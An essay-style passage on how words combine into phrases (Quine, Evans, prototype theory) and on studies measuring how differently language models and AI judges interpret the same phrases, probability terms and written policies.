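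The problem can also arise between two speakers of English. Quine allows a further test within one language: asking whether the speaker accepts "All Fs are Gs and vice versa". An English speaker will accept this for bachelors and unmarried men but not for bachelors and parts of bachelors. The test works only if the linguist already knows what the speaker means by "all" and "are". Testers who question two agents in English usually assume they know this.

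### Evans and the white rabbit

In *Identity and Predication* (1975), Gareth Evans challenged Quine's conclusion by looking at how nouns combine with adjectives. Speakers' responses to a phrase can distinguish two readings that their responses to a single word could not. For example, when shown a brown rabbit with one white foot, a speaker who means "rabbit" by "gavagai" will dissent from "white gavagai", but a speaker who means "undetached rabbit part" should assent, because the foot is a white rabbit part.

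To keep the second reading for someone who dissents, a follower of Quine has to give "white" another meaning. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out Evans's objection as a choice between three proposals, all of which fail:

- "White" applies to anything that is itself white. The foot then makes the brown rabbit a case of "white gavagai".
- "White" applies only to parts of white rabbits. This gives the right answer for rabbits, but nothing could be a white house.
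- "White" applies to parts of any white thing. Houses are no longer a problem, but the foot is a white thing, so its parts count as white and the brown rabbit passes again.

Evans conceded that he had not ruled out every possible proposal, and Williams constructs a better one, in which "white" applies to a part if the whole it belongs to has a white outer surface. The noun determines which whole that is: the rabbit in "white rabbit", the foot in "white foot" and the house in "white house". A brown rabbit with a white foot therefore does not count as a white rabbit, though its foot counts as a white foot.

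The drawback is that almost every adjective now depends on context, and nouns still pose a problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that any part of a rabbit's ear is also part of a rabbit. If both nouns apply to parts, "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true, but no ordinary speaker would accept it. Williams could avoid this by letting the nouns depend on context too, but found no good reason why the context could not change between "rabbit" and "ear", which would make the sentence true again.

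The rabbit-stage interpretation holds up better. Evans objected that it could not make sense of a remark like "A rabbit was running", since the stage in view now did not exist earlier. Williams answers that the remark is true if there was a running rabbit stage at some past time. Saying that a rabbit now sitting still was running is true as long as an earlier stage of the same rabbit was running.

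Williams concludes that the case for reading "rabbit" as "rabbit stage" looks strong, because the two readings predict the same assents and dissents except in unusual contexts. The case for "undetached rabbit part" is weaker, because that reading goes wrong in ordinary sentences. This seems fair, though Williams tested the readings on a fragment of English, and a larger fragment might raise new problems. It also leaves room for Evans's more general objection that a good account of a language should be simple, since a theory on which "rabbit" means "rabbit" needs none of the adjustments that the other readings do.

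Evans and Quine both look for evidence in phrases, and neither thinks that verdicts on a single word could settle what it applies to. Evans thinks that phrases narrow this down, but Quine thinks that a translator can reinterpret the rest of the phrase.

### Counting frauds at the bank

Schoenegger and colleagues define stimulus meaning for a "term T", citing Quine's book. But an agent asked "fraud?" about a payment accepts or rejects a one-word sentence, as Quine's speaker does when asked "Gavagai?". The test shows for which events the agent accepts the sentence, but not which things in those events it would count as frauds.

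Language models learn from human writing, so it would be surprising if one meant "rabbit part" by "rabbit". Quine also expects his linguist to settle on "Rabbit" almost at once, by assuming that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits. Words like "fraud", "attack" and "incident" are a more realistic worry, because people disagree about what they cover.

In an invented example, a thief makes ten payments of €400 with a stolen card. One of the bank's agents treats the whole scheme as a fraud, and the other treats each payment as a fraud. Testers show them the ten payments along with many honest ones, and ask each time whether "fraud" applies. Both agents assent to the ten and dissent from the rest, so the term passes. Then the agents receive instructions that contain phrases:

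| Instruction | Agent that counts schemes | Agent that counts payments |
|---|---|---|
| Block every payment that involves fraud | Blocks all ten | Blocks all ten |
| Close the account after three frauds | Leaves it open, having counted one | Closes it after the third payment |
| Report any fraud over €1,000 | Reports it when the total reaches €1,200 | Reports nothing |

The second agent is stricter about closing accounts and the first is stricter about reporting, so an operator could not correct for the difference by making one of them more cautious. The missing information here is what each agent counts as one fraud, whereas in Keenan's surgeon example it was how each agent grades skill.

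Schoenegger and colleagues could answer Quine with their claim that agents need only respond to shared events in ways that rarely diverge, and do not need identical internal representations. On this view, two agents that behave alike need not refer to the same things.

The reply is sound when applied to Quine's own conclusion. If the agent that counts payments also read "three frauds" as "payments from three schemes", and adjusted every other phrase to match, it would act exactly like the other agent. The two agents would be like the first and last rows of the gavagai table, and the operator would have no reason to care which was which. The reply also holds for instructions that depend only on verdicts the testers have checked, such as blocking payments.

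Quine holds that behaviour can also settle what a speaker means by "and", "or" and "not", so it can cover some combinations of verdicts. For example, a word means "and" if the speaker accepts two sentences joined by it exactly when he accepts both of them separately. Testers could use this to find out which rule an agent follows for "high-risk", but they would have to ask about the whole phrase as well as its words.

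Putting an adjective before a noun requires one thing to fit both words, which joining two sentences with "and" does not. If a brown rabbit sits beside a white wall, a speaker may accept both "White" and "Rabbit" but reject "White rabbit". Similarly, a day's account activity can include a large salary and a small fraud but no large fraud. So even for intersective adjectives, agreement on the two words carries over to the phrase only if the agents are judging the same single thing, and they may not be when an event contains several things.

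The reply fails when an instruction depends on a phrase that the testers have not tried and for which the agents have not adjusted their readings to match. The two agents then do different things with the same account. This is a failure by the protocol's own standard, which is behaviour, and people can notice it without a theory of reference.

Quine's argument also bears on how to repair such a disagreement. If the agents answer "Is this the same fraud as that?" differently, the operator cannot tell from their verdicts whether they differ over "fraud" or "same". The operator could tell the agent that counts payments to read "the same fraud" as "part of the same scheme". That would fix this question, but the agents would still disagree about "three frauds" and "a fraud over €1,000" until someone adjusted those phrases too. Telling the agent that a fraud is a whole scheme should fix all of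 them at once, which is a practical reason to prefer the simpler reading, as Evans does. Retesting the agent on "fraud" alone could not confirm the repair, because it would give the same verdicts on the ten payments as before.

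## How people and language models combine adjectives and nouns

To certify that two agents use "pet" and "fish" the same way, testers would probably start with clear cases, such as cats and dogs for "pet" and cod and trout for "fish." Most agents would agree on all four, but none of them is a pet fish. Goldfish and guppies are, and they are unusual both as pets and as fish. Agreement on the typical examples of each word therefore doesn't show how the agents will use the phrase "pet fish."

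The example comes from a long-running debate in psychology about prototype theory. According to this theory, people represent a category by a prototype, a set of properties that its members typically share and that distinguish them from other things (Hampton and Jönsson, 2012, *Typicality and Compositionality*). The prototype of a bird might include flying, having a beak and hatching from an egg. The more closely something matches the prototype, the more typical it seems and the more readily people put it in the category.

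### The pet fish problem

In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith asked how people get from the typicality of a thing for each word to its typicality for the phrase. Most prototype theorists then relied on fuzzy set theory, which replaces "in" and "out" with degrees of membership between 0 and 1. For a phrase like "pet fish", it takes the lower of the two degrees:

c(pet fish) = min(c(pet), c(fish))

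If a guppy scores 0.7 as a pet and 0.3 as a fish, the rule gives it the lower score, 0.3, as a pet fish. Osherson and Smith objected that a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of either a pet or a fish.

At first they had only their own intuitions to support this. A year later, Smith and Osherson reported a test with 48 pictures in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory*. On a 10-point scale, one group of 20 people rated how good an example each picture was of an adjective, a second group did the same for a noun, and a third for the whole phrase. The averages below are for pictures that clearly had the property, such as a picture of a brown apple for "brown apple".

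| Kind of phrase | Adjective | Noun | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adjective counts against the noun ("brown apple") | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |
| The adjective counts in favour of the noun ("red apple") | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| The adjective makes little difference ("sliced apple") | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |

In every row the phrase scored higher than the lower-scoring of its two words, and for phrases like "brown apple" the gap was almost half the scale. Averaging the two words' scores also gives a result that is too low. Taking the higher score works for the last two rows, but in the first row it gives 6.93, while the phrase scored 8.52.

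Hampton and Jönsson mention later experiments in which the guppy did not show the effect, though many other things do. They also retell an argument by Osherson and Smith about a shape halfway between a circle and a square. The shape is as good a circle as it is a square, but it is a much better "round square" than "round circle". A formula that worked from degrees would start from the same two numbers for both phrases, so it would give both the same result. A certification protocol that recorded degrees instead of assent and dissent would have the same problem.

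### Sports that are also games

Osherson and Smith came to treat typicality and membership as separate. They held that a creature is a pet fish only if it is both a pet and a fish, however typical it is. The psychologist James Hampton tested whether people follow that rule.

Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, describes an experiment from the 1980s with 36 people and 43 leisure activities. Each person judged whether each activity was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later, they judged which activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They accepted 25% of the activities they had called games but not sports, and 54% of those they had called sports but not games. They made the opposite mistake, rejecting an activity they had put in both categories, only 11% of the time.

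Other combinations gave similar results. In one of Hampton's studies, nobody called a mushroom a fruit and only half called it a vegetable, but 90% agreed that it was "either a fruit or a vegetable". In an experiment by Martin Jönsson, people watched a video of a man smoking while he walked in an untypical way. All of them said he was smoking, 39% said he was walking, and 70% said he was "smoking and walking", which is almost exactly the average of the other two figures.

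Hampton's participants might simply have changed their minds over the four weeks. *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?* (Chater, Lyon and Myers, 1990) tested this possibility. If people always require an item to fit both words but waver about individual items, they should accept about as many items for the phrase on the second occasion as they accepted for both words on the first, so errors in the two directions should balance. Eight students judged six pairs of categories. In 15.6% of responses, they accepted an item for the phrase after rejecting it for at least one word, and in 2.9% they rejected an item after accepting it for both. The group was small, but the imbalance persisted in another experiment that asked only about membership, not typicality. People became even more lenient when a phrase combined three categories. If agents behave like this, they may apply "urgent" more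 loosely in "urgent foreign complaint" than in "urgent complaint".

Hampton's explanation is that people pool the features of the two categories. Suppose each category has three typical features, and a thing needs two of them to belong. The compound category then has six features, and a thing needs four of them. Something with all three features of the first category and one of the second doesn't belong to the second category, but it does belong to the compound, because its strong match with the first category makes up for its weak match with the second.

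Pooling is a composition rule, and two agents could easily differ over it. For example, two help desk agents might look for the same three signs of an urgent message and the same three signs of a complaint, and require two signs for each word. One agent calls a message an "urgent complaint" if it passes for both words, and the other if it has any four of the six signs. If all 64 combinations of signs are equally common, the first agent accepts 16 of them and the second accepts 22, so they disagree on 9.4% of messages. Testers would not find this disagreement by checking each word separately or by comparing the agents' lists of signs.

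### Whether prototypes compose

Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red herring and the pet fish*, drew the more radical conclusion that concepts cannot be prototypes, which they considered "as near to certain as anything in cognitive science ever gets". They argued that concepts must be compositional, because people can understand any number of new phrases, and that prototypes are not compositional.

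Evidence from unfamiliar phrases supports their second premise. In *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, Del Pinal describes a study in which people listed the typical features of an "arctic bicycle". They mentioned spiked tyres, which are not typical of arctic things or of bicycles. For a "hospital bicycle", people listed meters and dials. Familiar phrases also gain and lose features. Hampton found that people expect pet birds to live in cages and to talk, but not to be cuddly, as pets are, or to fly south in winter, as birds do.

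Hampton and Jönsson accept that prototypes are not compositional in the strict sense and weaken the principle instead. On their version, the content of a compound depends on its parts and how they combine, "together with general knowledge". For two agents, that adds an input to the formula:

mᵢ(XY) = rᵢ(mᵢ(X), mᵢ(Y), kᵢ)

Here mᵢ(X) has to stand for agent i's prototype of X, not just its extension, and kᵢ is what the agent knows about the world. Two agents could share both prototypes and the rule and still disagree about arctic bicycles, because only one of them knows that tyres slip on ice.

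Del Pinal thinks this gives up too much, and that prototypes do compose. Beliefs and context can affect which of the many things a person knows about a word come to mind, but after that no further beliefs affect how the words combine, so the combination can follow a simple procedure. For "purple apple", the procedure takes the apple prototype, replaces red with purple, gives colour more weight and leaves the other features unchanged.

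The dispute matters for the theory of concepts, but it matters less for testing agents. On both accounts, background knowledge can affect what the phrase means, either while the words combine or just before. Asking about "arctic" and "bicycle" separately would probably not bring up tyres.

### Is a fake crowd still a crowd?

Language models are trained on so much text that almost any ordinary phrase may already be in their training data. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, therefore looked for phrases that were probably new to the models but easy for people to understand. They used human judgements that Ross and others had collected for 102 nouns and 12 adjectives. The noun normally still applies to the thing described when it follows one of six adjectives, such as "homemade", but is traditionally thought not to apply after the other six, such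 as "fake" and "counterfeit". Of the 798 pairs that made sense, 180 never occurred in C4, a large collection of web text used in place of the models' undisclosed training data.

For each adjective-noun pair, people answered a question such as "Is a fake crowd a crowd?" on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". Their answers depended on the noun as well as the adjective. They never counted a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill, but they typically counted a fake watch as a watch. They disagreed widely about a fake crowd. Adding "homemade" normally doesn't change whether the noun applies, but the answer was less clear for "homemade cat".

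Some of the variation disappears when people know the situation. A fake crowd of paid actors is plausibly a crowd, but a fake crowd of painted dummies on a film set is less plausibly one. For 28 of the pairs, the researchers used two short descriptions, each written to favour a different answer. Given these descriptions, the best models, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral, chose the intended answer about as often as people did. Nearly all the models did as well on phrases absent from C4 as on common ones.

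Without a description there is no single right answer, so Ross and colleagues compared the spread of a model's ratings with the spread of people's ratings. Even models with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, produced a human-like spread on at most 75% of the pairs. They did worst on pairs where people disagreed. One measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Llama 3 70B had the best overall score, 0.17, mostly because of adjectives like "homemade", for which the answer is nearly always yes. For adjectives like "fake" it scored 0.26, worse than the 0.20 of a baseline that gives all five answers the same probability.

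### Composition or analogy

Good judgements about new phrases don't prove that a model composes their meanings from the meanings of their words. It might infer that a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf because a counterfeit watch is still a watch and both are accessories. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, built a program that works only by this kind of analogy. It stored people's ratings for 279 common pairs and predicted the ratings for other pairs from up to five similar ones.

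On the phrases absent from C4, the program's lowest divergence from people was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B. It did especially badly on phrases like "homemade money", where the adjective has an unusual effect. Its successes and failures explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's, so the two probably worked differently. Ross and colleagues concluded that models like Llama are likely to be composing the meanings of phrases, as people do.

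That seems the best reading of the evidence, though it depends on ruling out one other explanation. The researchers acknowledge that 279 pairs may have been too few for the program to find good analogies, and a language model has far more phrases to draw on.

All these models are old. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) now covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and asks them to invent concepts by recombining parts of existing ones. In one task, blending, the model merges selected parts of two concepts into a third with properties of its own. The models were 10 to 16 percentage points worse at discovering blends than associations and analogies.

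One in five of the models' invented concepts included at least two properties that another model had also invented for the same item. Models from the same provider were 2.3 times as likely to reuse each other's properties as models from different providers. Two agents from one provider may therefore fill in what a new phrase leaves unstated more similarly than two agents from different providers would, but this is only weak evidence because inventing a concept is different from deciding what a phrase covers.

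### "Very likely" and other phrases of probability

Probability phrases are easier to compare than phrases about crowds, because testers can ask for a number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions into probabilities from 0 to 100, ten times each. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They disagreed most about "possible", which they put at about 51 on average, while people put it at 37.

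Adding a modifier did not necessarily increase disagreement between models. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their values would add up to 100. The models' sums fell short by 4.3 points on average, with a standard deviation across models of 5.4. For "very likely" and "very unlikely" the average shortfall was again 4.3 points, but the standard deviation was only 2.9. This is indirect evidence, because differences between models can cancel out in a sum. But it is plausible that "very" reduces disagreement, since it pushes both words towards the ends of the scale, where there is less room to differ.

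In another condition, where the models had to explain their numbers, each model's answers became more consistent but differed more from the other models' answers. An operator who asks two agents to think carefully about a phrase before using it may therefore find that each agent interprets the phrase more consistently but that the two agree less.

A model may also use a phrase differently from people. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of the numbers people attach to 115 expressions, such as 0 for "impossible", 0.50 for "tossup" and 0.99 for "definite". They checked whether these numbers predicted when two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, were right. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. Duan and colleagues got better predictions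 by fitting a separate table to each model. An agent that receives "very likely" from another agent would therefore need the sender's table to interpret it properly.

One table per model may still be too few, because the meaning of a phrase like "likely" can depend on the event it describes. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take such phrases to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. If "likely" already means a higher probability for a severe harm, a risk matrix that combines likelihood with severity counts the severity twice. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave an expression a higher number when they treated the attached statement as true, an effect much larger than in people. Two agents that assess a customer differently could therefore interpret "fraud is likely" differently, even if they agree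 on what "likely" means in the abstract.

There is less evidence on adjectives such as "tall". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example of a babysitter who calls a five-year-old boy of 130 cm "quite tall", meaning tall for his age. An agent that receives the sentence but not the boy's age cannot work out the comparison class. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, the study of Claude Haiku, leaves a comparison with people to future work.

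### Sensible readings that differ

Ross and colleagues measured how closely a model matches people, which is the wrong target for two agents that need to agree. Suppose seven of twelve people say a fake crowd is a crowd and the other five say it is not. Two of these people, picked at random, would disagree 53% of the time. A model that matched the group perfectly, drawing each answer from the same distribution, would contradict a second copy of itself just under half the time. Both copies would be combining the words sensibly, but a perfect score on the benchmark would not help them work together. If each copy always gave its most probable answer, they would always agree but would match the people less closely.

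The short descriptions in the 2024 experiment are a more promising model for agents, because a few words of detail were often enough to settle how a phrase was read. But the sender has to know which detail is missing. If an online shop tells two agents to delete "fake reviews", one might delete reviews by real customers who received a discount for writing them, while the other leaves those up. Adding a sentence about discounts would settle that case, but the agents could still disagree about an honest review that a customer asked a chatbot to write.

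## Language models that read the same policy differently

An operator who wants two agents to treat "fake reviews" alike will probably give both the same written policy. Models often disagree even then. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often, but it is harder to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the way words combine.

### Three judges and one specification

OpenAI publishes a specification, a long document on how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to three leading models of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether each of 5,000 responses by OpenAI models complied with it. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%.

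These figures look better than they are, because judges who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average agreement between pairs of judges, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how common each answer is. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%, an average of 40%. Two judges who each flagged 40% at random would both flag 16% of the responses and both pass 36%, so they would agree on 52%. The actual pairs agreed on 72.3% on average, so kappa is (0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42.

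The flag rates and the agreement between Claude and o3 imply that Claude flagged and o3 passed about 22.5% of all responses, while o3 flagged and Claude passed about 10%. Claude was therefore not simply the strictest judge, and an operator could not fix the disagreement by making one judge more lenient.

The requests were also unusually hard because Zhang and colleagues generated them to force a choice between two values. The judges would probably agree more often on everyday requests. Some of the disagreement may come from conflicts within the specification. For example, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also withhold some information that could be dangerous.

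### "Regulated advice"

In one disputed case, a user asked for a breakdown of a bank's method for assessing loan risk, for educational purposes. The assistant replied that it had no access to any bank's method and gave a simplified example instead. o3 counted the example as financial advice under the specification's "Avoid regulated advice" section and flagged the response for having no disclaimer. Claude passed the response because the example was educational and revealed nothing confidential.

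At least three differences could explain these verdicts:

- The judges may differ over "advice". It could cover any information that someone might act on, or only a recommendation to a particular person.
- They may agree on both words but combine them differently. "Regulated advice" could mean advice about a regulated industry, such as banking, or advice that only a licensed person may give. A lesson on how banks assess loans fits the first reading better than the second.
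- They may agree that the example is regulated advice, but disagree about whether its educational purpose makes a disclaimer unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disputed cases and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. This finding doesn't rule out any of the three explanations.

### Returning a purchase

Agents that deal with customers have to act on a policy as well as interpret it. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ambiguous passages from Amazon's returns policy. It paired 40 return requests with 10 customer personalities to make 400 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B each played the service agent, and another model played the customer. The seven possible outcomes included a full refund, a refusal and a transfer to a human.

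All four agents reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. Four-way agreement is a demanding standard, so comparing two runs at a time is more informative. Borkakoty and colleagues did this for 98 of the scenarios.

| Runs compared | Same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with itself | 28.6% |
| A model with itself, average of all four | 44.7% |
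| Models from different companies, average | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 | 21.1% |

Two agents that picked outcomes at random, in the proportions that the four models produced overall, would agree about 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with each other only slightly more often, although both come from OpenAI. But even a model that reads the policy in one fixed way would not always reach the same outcome in the same scenario, because the simulated customer's replies varied and could give the agent different accounts of what had happened to the product.

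Randomness seems to matter less when the models see the same text. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three models scored the same outputs, and the scores varied two to four times as much between models as between reruns of the same model.

Borkakoty and colleagues can't trace the disagreement to particular phrases, because each request involved about three ambiguities on average. One type, which they call coordination ambiguity, concerns combinations of terms joined by "and" or "or", or placed in a list, that can be read in several ways. For example, the policy requires items to be in "original or unused condition", with tags attached and in the manufacturer's packaging, but doesn't specify whether a missing tag rules out a refund or only reduces it.

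They also gave the agents a policy with the ambiguities resolved. A model that graded the conversations rated the agents' adherence to the policy 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale. This is evidence that clearer text improves decisions, but the scores do not measure whether the agents' outcomes became more alike. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that detailed rules raised agreement between most pairs of models, while adding only the reasons for the rules made little difference.

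### Narrow and broad readings

In *Yates*, the justices disagreed partly about how far a law's purpose should limit its words. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions on how to settle such questions make language models more consistent. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They had five open models judge whether responses from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

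For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the scenarios. They disagreed in 21% of scenarios for a rule on respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion, but in 94% for one that requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment.

He and colleagues then told the judges how to read the rules. The narrow instruction was to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and the broad one was to apply each rule in the way that best served its purpose. To find each model's default reading, the researchers looked at scenarios where the two instructions led a judge to opposite verdicts. Without either instruction, all five models favoured the broad reading overall, but most favoured the narrow one for some rules, such as one against toxicity, racism and sexism. A model's overall tendency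 therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will read a particular rule.

The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. The figures below are averages over 5,000 scenarios for the five rules that had caused the most disagreement in a smaller sample.

| Rule (shortened) | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Every word adds meaning |
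|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The last column shows the instruction that worked best on average out of the 12, which was to avoid readings that make any word redundant. It removed a little under a quarter of the disagreement. The instructions to read narrowly and to read broadly each removed about an eighth, and the broad one did not reduce disagreement about the rule on human control.

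Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. In this test, one model judged each scenario once under each of the 12 instructions. The entropy of a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when the rule became an order not to "promote or condone" them. The new rule is easier to apply but requires less, since a soup recipe satisfies it without opposing torture. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the meaning had largely survived. Another rewriting method turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement for a "safety-promoting song or rhyme".

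Agreement is therefore not enough as a goal. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of whether models can identify which rules an automated checker could verify, more prescriptive instructions raised kappa on regulatory text from 0.20–0.50 to 0.55–0.69, but the extra agreement did not correspond to the right answers. Rewriting a policy may also help only some agents. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that changing a policy's wording changed models' verdicts, but on different items for different models.

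### Ambiguity as disagreement over cases

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define a policy's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it. Each rater considers a case and answers two questions: whether the policy permits it, and whether the policy prohibits it. A rater who answers yes and then no gets a score of 1, and one who answers no and then yes gets 0. Someone who gives the same answer to both questions gets 0.5, because the policy has not settled the case for them. If x̄ is the average score, the disagreement on the case is

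d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

and the policy's ambiguity is the average of d over all the cases.

Suppose there are two raters. If one is sure that the policy permits the case and the other is sure that it does not, x̄ is 0.5 and d is 1. If both are undecided, x̄ is again 0.5 and d is again 1. The formula splits into two parts that distinguish these situations:

d = 4 × (average of x(1 − x)) + 4 × (variance of x)

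The first part measures indecision within raters and the second measures disagreement between them. The certification protocol sets neutral verdicts aside, so it counts only conflicts between definite ones. An operator needs to know about both, because two undecided agents may still act differently when they have to choose.

Dong and colleagues had 30 people apply each of 20 policies on campus speech to 20 real controversies, then had a language model simulate raters doing the same. The human and simulated rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a moderate correlation of 0.48. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly gave a much weaker correlation. For another test, they built a set of policies in which some sounded decisive but led to conflicting verdicts. The direct ratings ranked these policies in almost the reverse of the correct order. Although the set was designed to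 expose that weakness, the result shows that a phrase can look clear until someone applies it to cases.

The measure gives one score for a whole policy, so it does not show which phrase is responsible. A tester could narrow this down by scoring two versions of a policy that differ in only one phrase.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these four studies tested the component words separately. The disagreement they found could come from single terms, the way terms combine, conflicting principles or randomness. An experiment on "original or unused condition" could separate these causes.

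The "or" in that phrase may offer alternatives, so that either condition is enough, or restate the first word, as in "original, that is, unused", so that an item has to meet both. Two agents could agree on each condition and still disagree about the second and third items below.

| Returned item | In original condition? | Unused? | If either is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle in a sealed box | Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept |
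| Jacket worn once, with no marks | Yes | No | Accept | Reject |
| Lamp never switched on, but scratched | No | Yes | Accept | Reject |
| Worn-out shoes | No | No | Reject | Reject |

The experiment would have four steps:

1. Testers give two agents the same written descriptions of returned items. They ask whether each item is in original condition (X), whether it is unused (Y), and whether it is in "original or unused condition" (XY). They do not ask what the agent would do about the return, which keeps other principles, such as pleasing the customer, out of the answer.
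2. They keep only the items on which the agents agree about both X and Y, and count the contradictions on XY among them. The items they drop show how much the agents disagree about single terms.
3. They ask each agent about XY again, count how often it contradicts itself, and subtract the average of the two agents' rates.
4. They repeat the experiment with the composition rule stated, for example "either condition is enough".

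The subtraction in step 3 has a simple justification. Suppose the agents assent to XY for a given item with probabilities p₁ and p₂, independently each time. They contradict each other with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Agent i contradicts its own rerun with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average for the two agents is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting this average from the first probability leaves

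(p₁ − p₂)²

This is zero if both agents are equally likely to assent, however erratic they are, and 1 if they always give opposite answers.

Suppose two agents judge 1,000 items and agree on both X and Y for 800. They contradict each other about XY on 120 of these, or 15%. When rerun, one agent contradicts itself 4% of the time and the other 6%, an average of 5%. Subtracting this average from 15% leaves a gap of 10 percentage points. When the testers state the rule, the agents contradict each other only 6% of the time and the rerun average stays at 5%, so the gap falls to 1 point. The unstated rule would then account for about nine of the ten points. If most of the gap had remained, the agents might be applying the stated rule badly, or a word might mean something different to them inside the phrase, as "high" can in "high-risk".

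A matching verdict on X or Y can be luck, so testers should repeat those questions too and keep only items with stable answers. They should also ask each question in a separate session. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three models judged texts against several criteria, either all at once or one at a time. The two methods gave different verdicts in 11.6% to 24.3% of cases, depending on the model. Rerunning the same request changed only 7.4% to 13.8% of verdicts, so the way of asking probably affected the results too. Unmarked jackets that someone has worn may be rare among real returns, so testers should look for such mixed cases and then adjust the results to match ordinary traffic.

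### Studies that come close

Several studies of models as judges have carried out parts of this experiment. *JudgeProfile* (2026) comes closest to step 2. It had 21 models choose the better of two responses and also compare the responses on up to 87 attributes. Two judges chose different winners 21.8% of the time when they disagreed on some attribute, and still did so 14.5% of the time when they agreed on every attribute for which both had given a stable answer. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from different ways of weighing the attributes. But the study did not correct the 14.5% for how often a judge changes its own choice when rerun, and it notes that noise and qualities outside its list may contribute.

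In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) varied the structure of rules for counsellors while keeping their meaning the same. Six models judged the same dialogues against rules phrased as plain statements, negations, conditions and exceptions, in Korean and English. The odds that two models would disagree were 5.6 times as high for the other three forms as for plain statements. Repeated runs of the same model agreed well (kappa 0.74 to 0.97), so randomness explains only part of the disagreement. One Korean rule prohibited counsellors from finishing the last turn without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised that the counsellor had summarised, but reversed the rule and reported a violation. A language model drafted all the rules and nobody reviewed them before the test, so some versions of the same rule may not have been exactly equivalent.

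Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, came closest to step 4. They told six models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria, so the models could not disagree about the components. They also gave the models the composition rule, under which a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise there is no winner. With their reasoning modes off, the models applied the rule perfectly when one response was at least as good on every criterion, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases when the criteria conflicted. Whenever a model kept its choice after the two responses swapped places, it had chosen the response that was better on more criteria, although the instructions ruled out majority voting. In a separate test of three models with reasoning switched on, only 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicting criteria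 broke the rule.

A stronger model, GPT-6.1-sol, then had to judge for itself how the responses did on the criteria. When the rule was stated, it never named a winner in 400 presentations of conflicting cases. Without the rule, it named a winner in 176 presentations, and in 119 of those it did not mention the trade-off. An agent that received only the verdict could not have told which composition rule the model had used.

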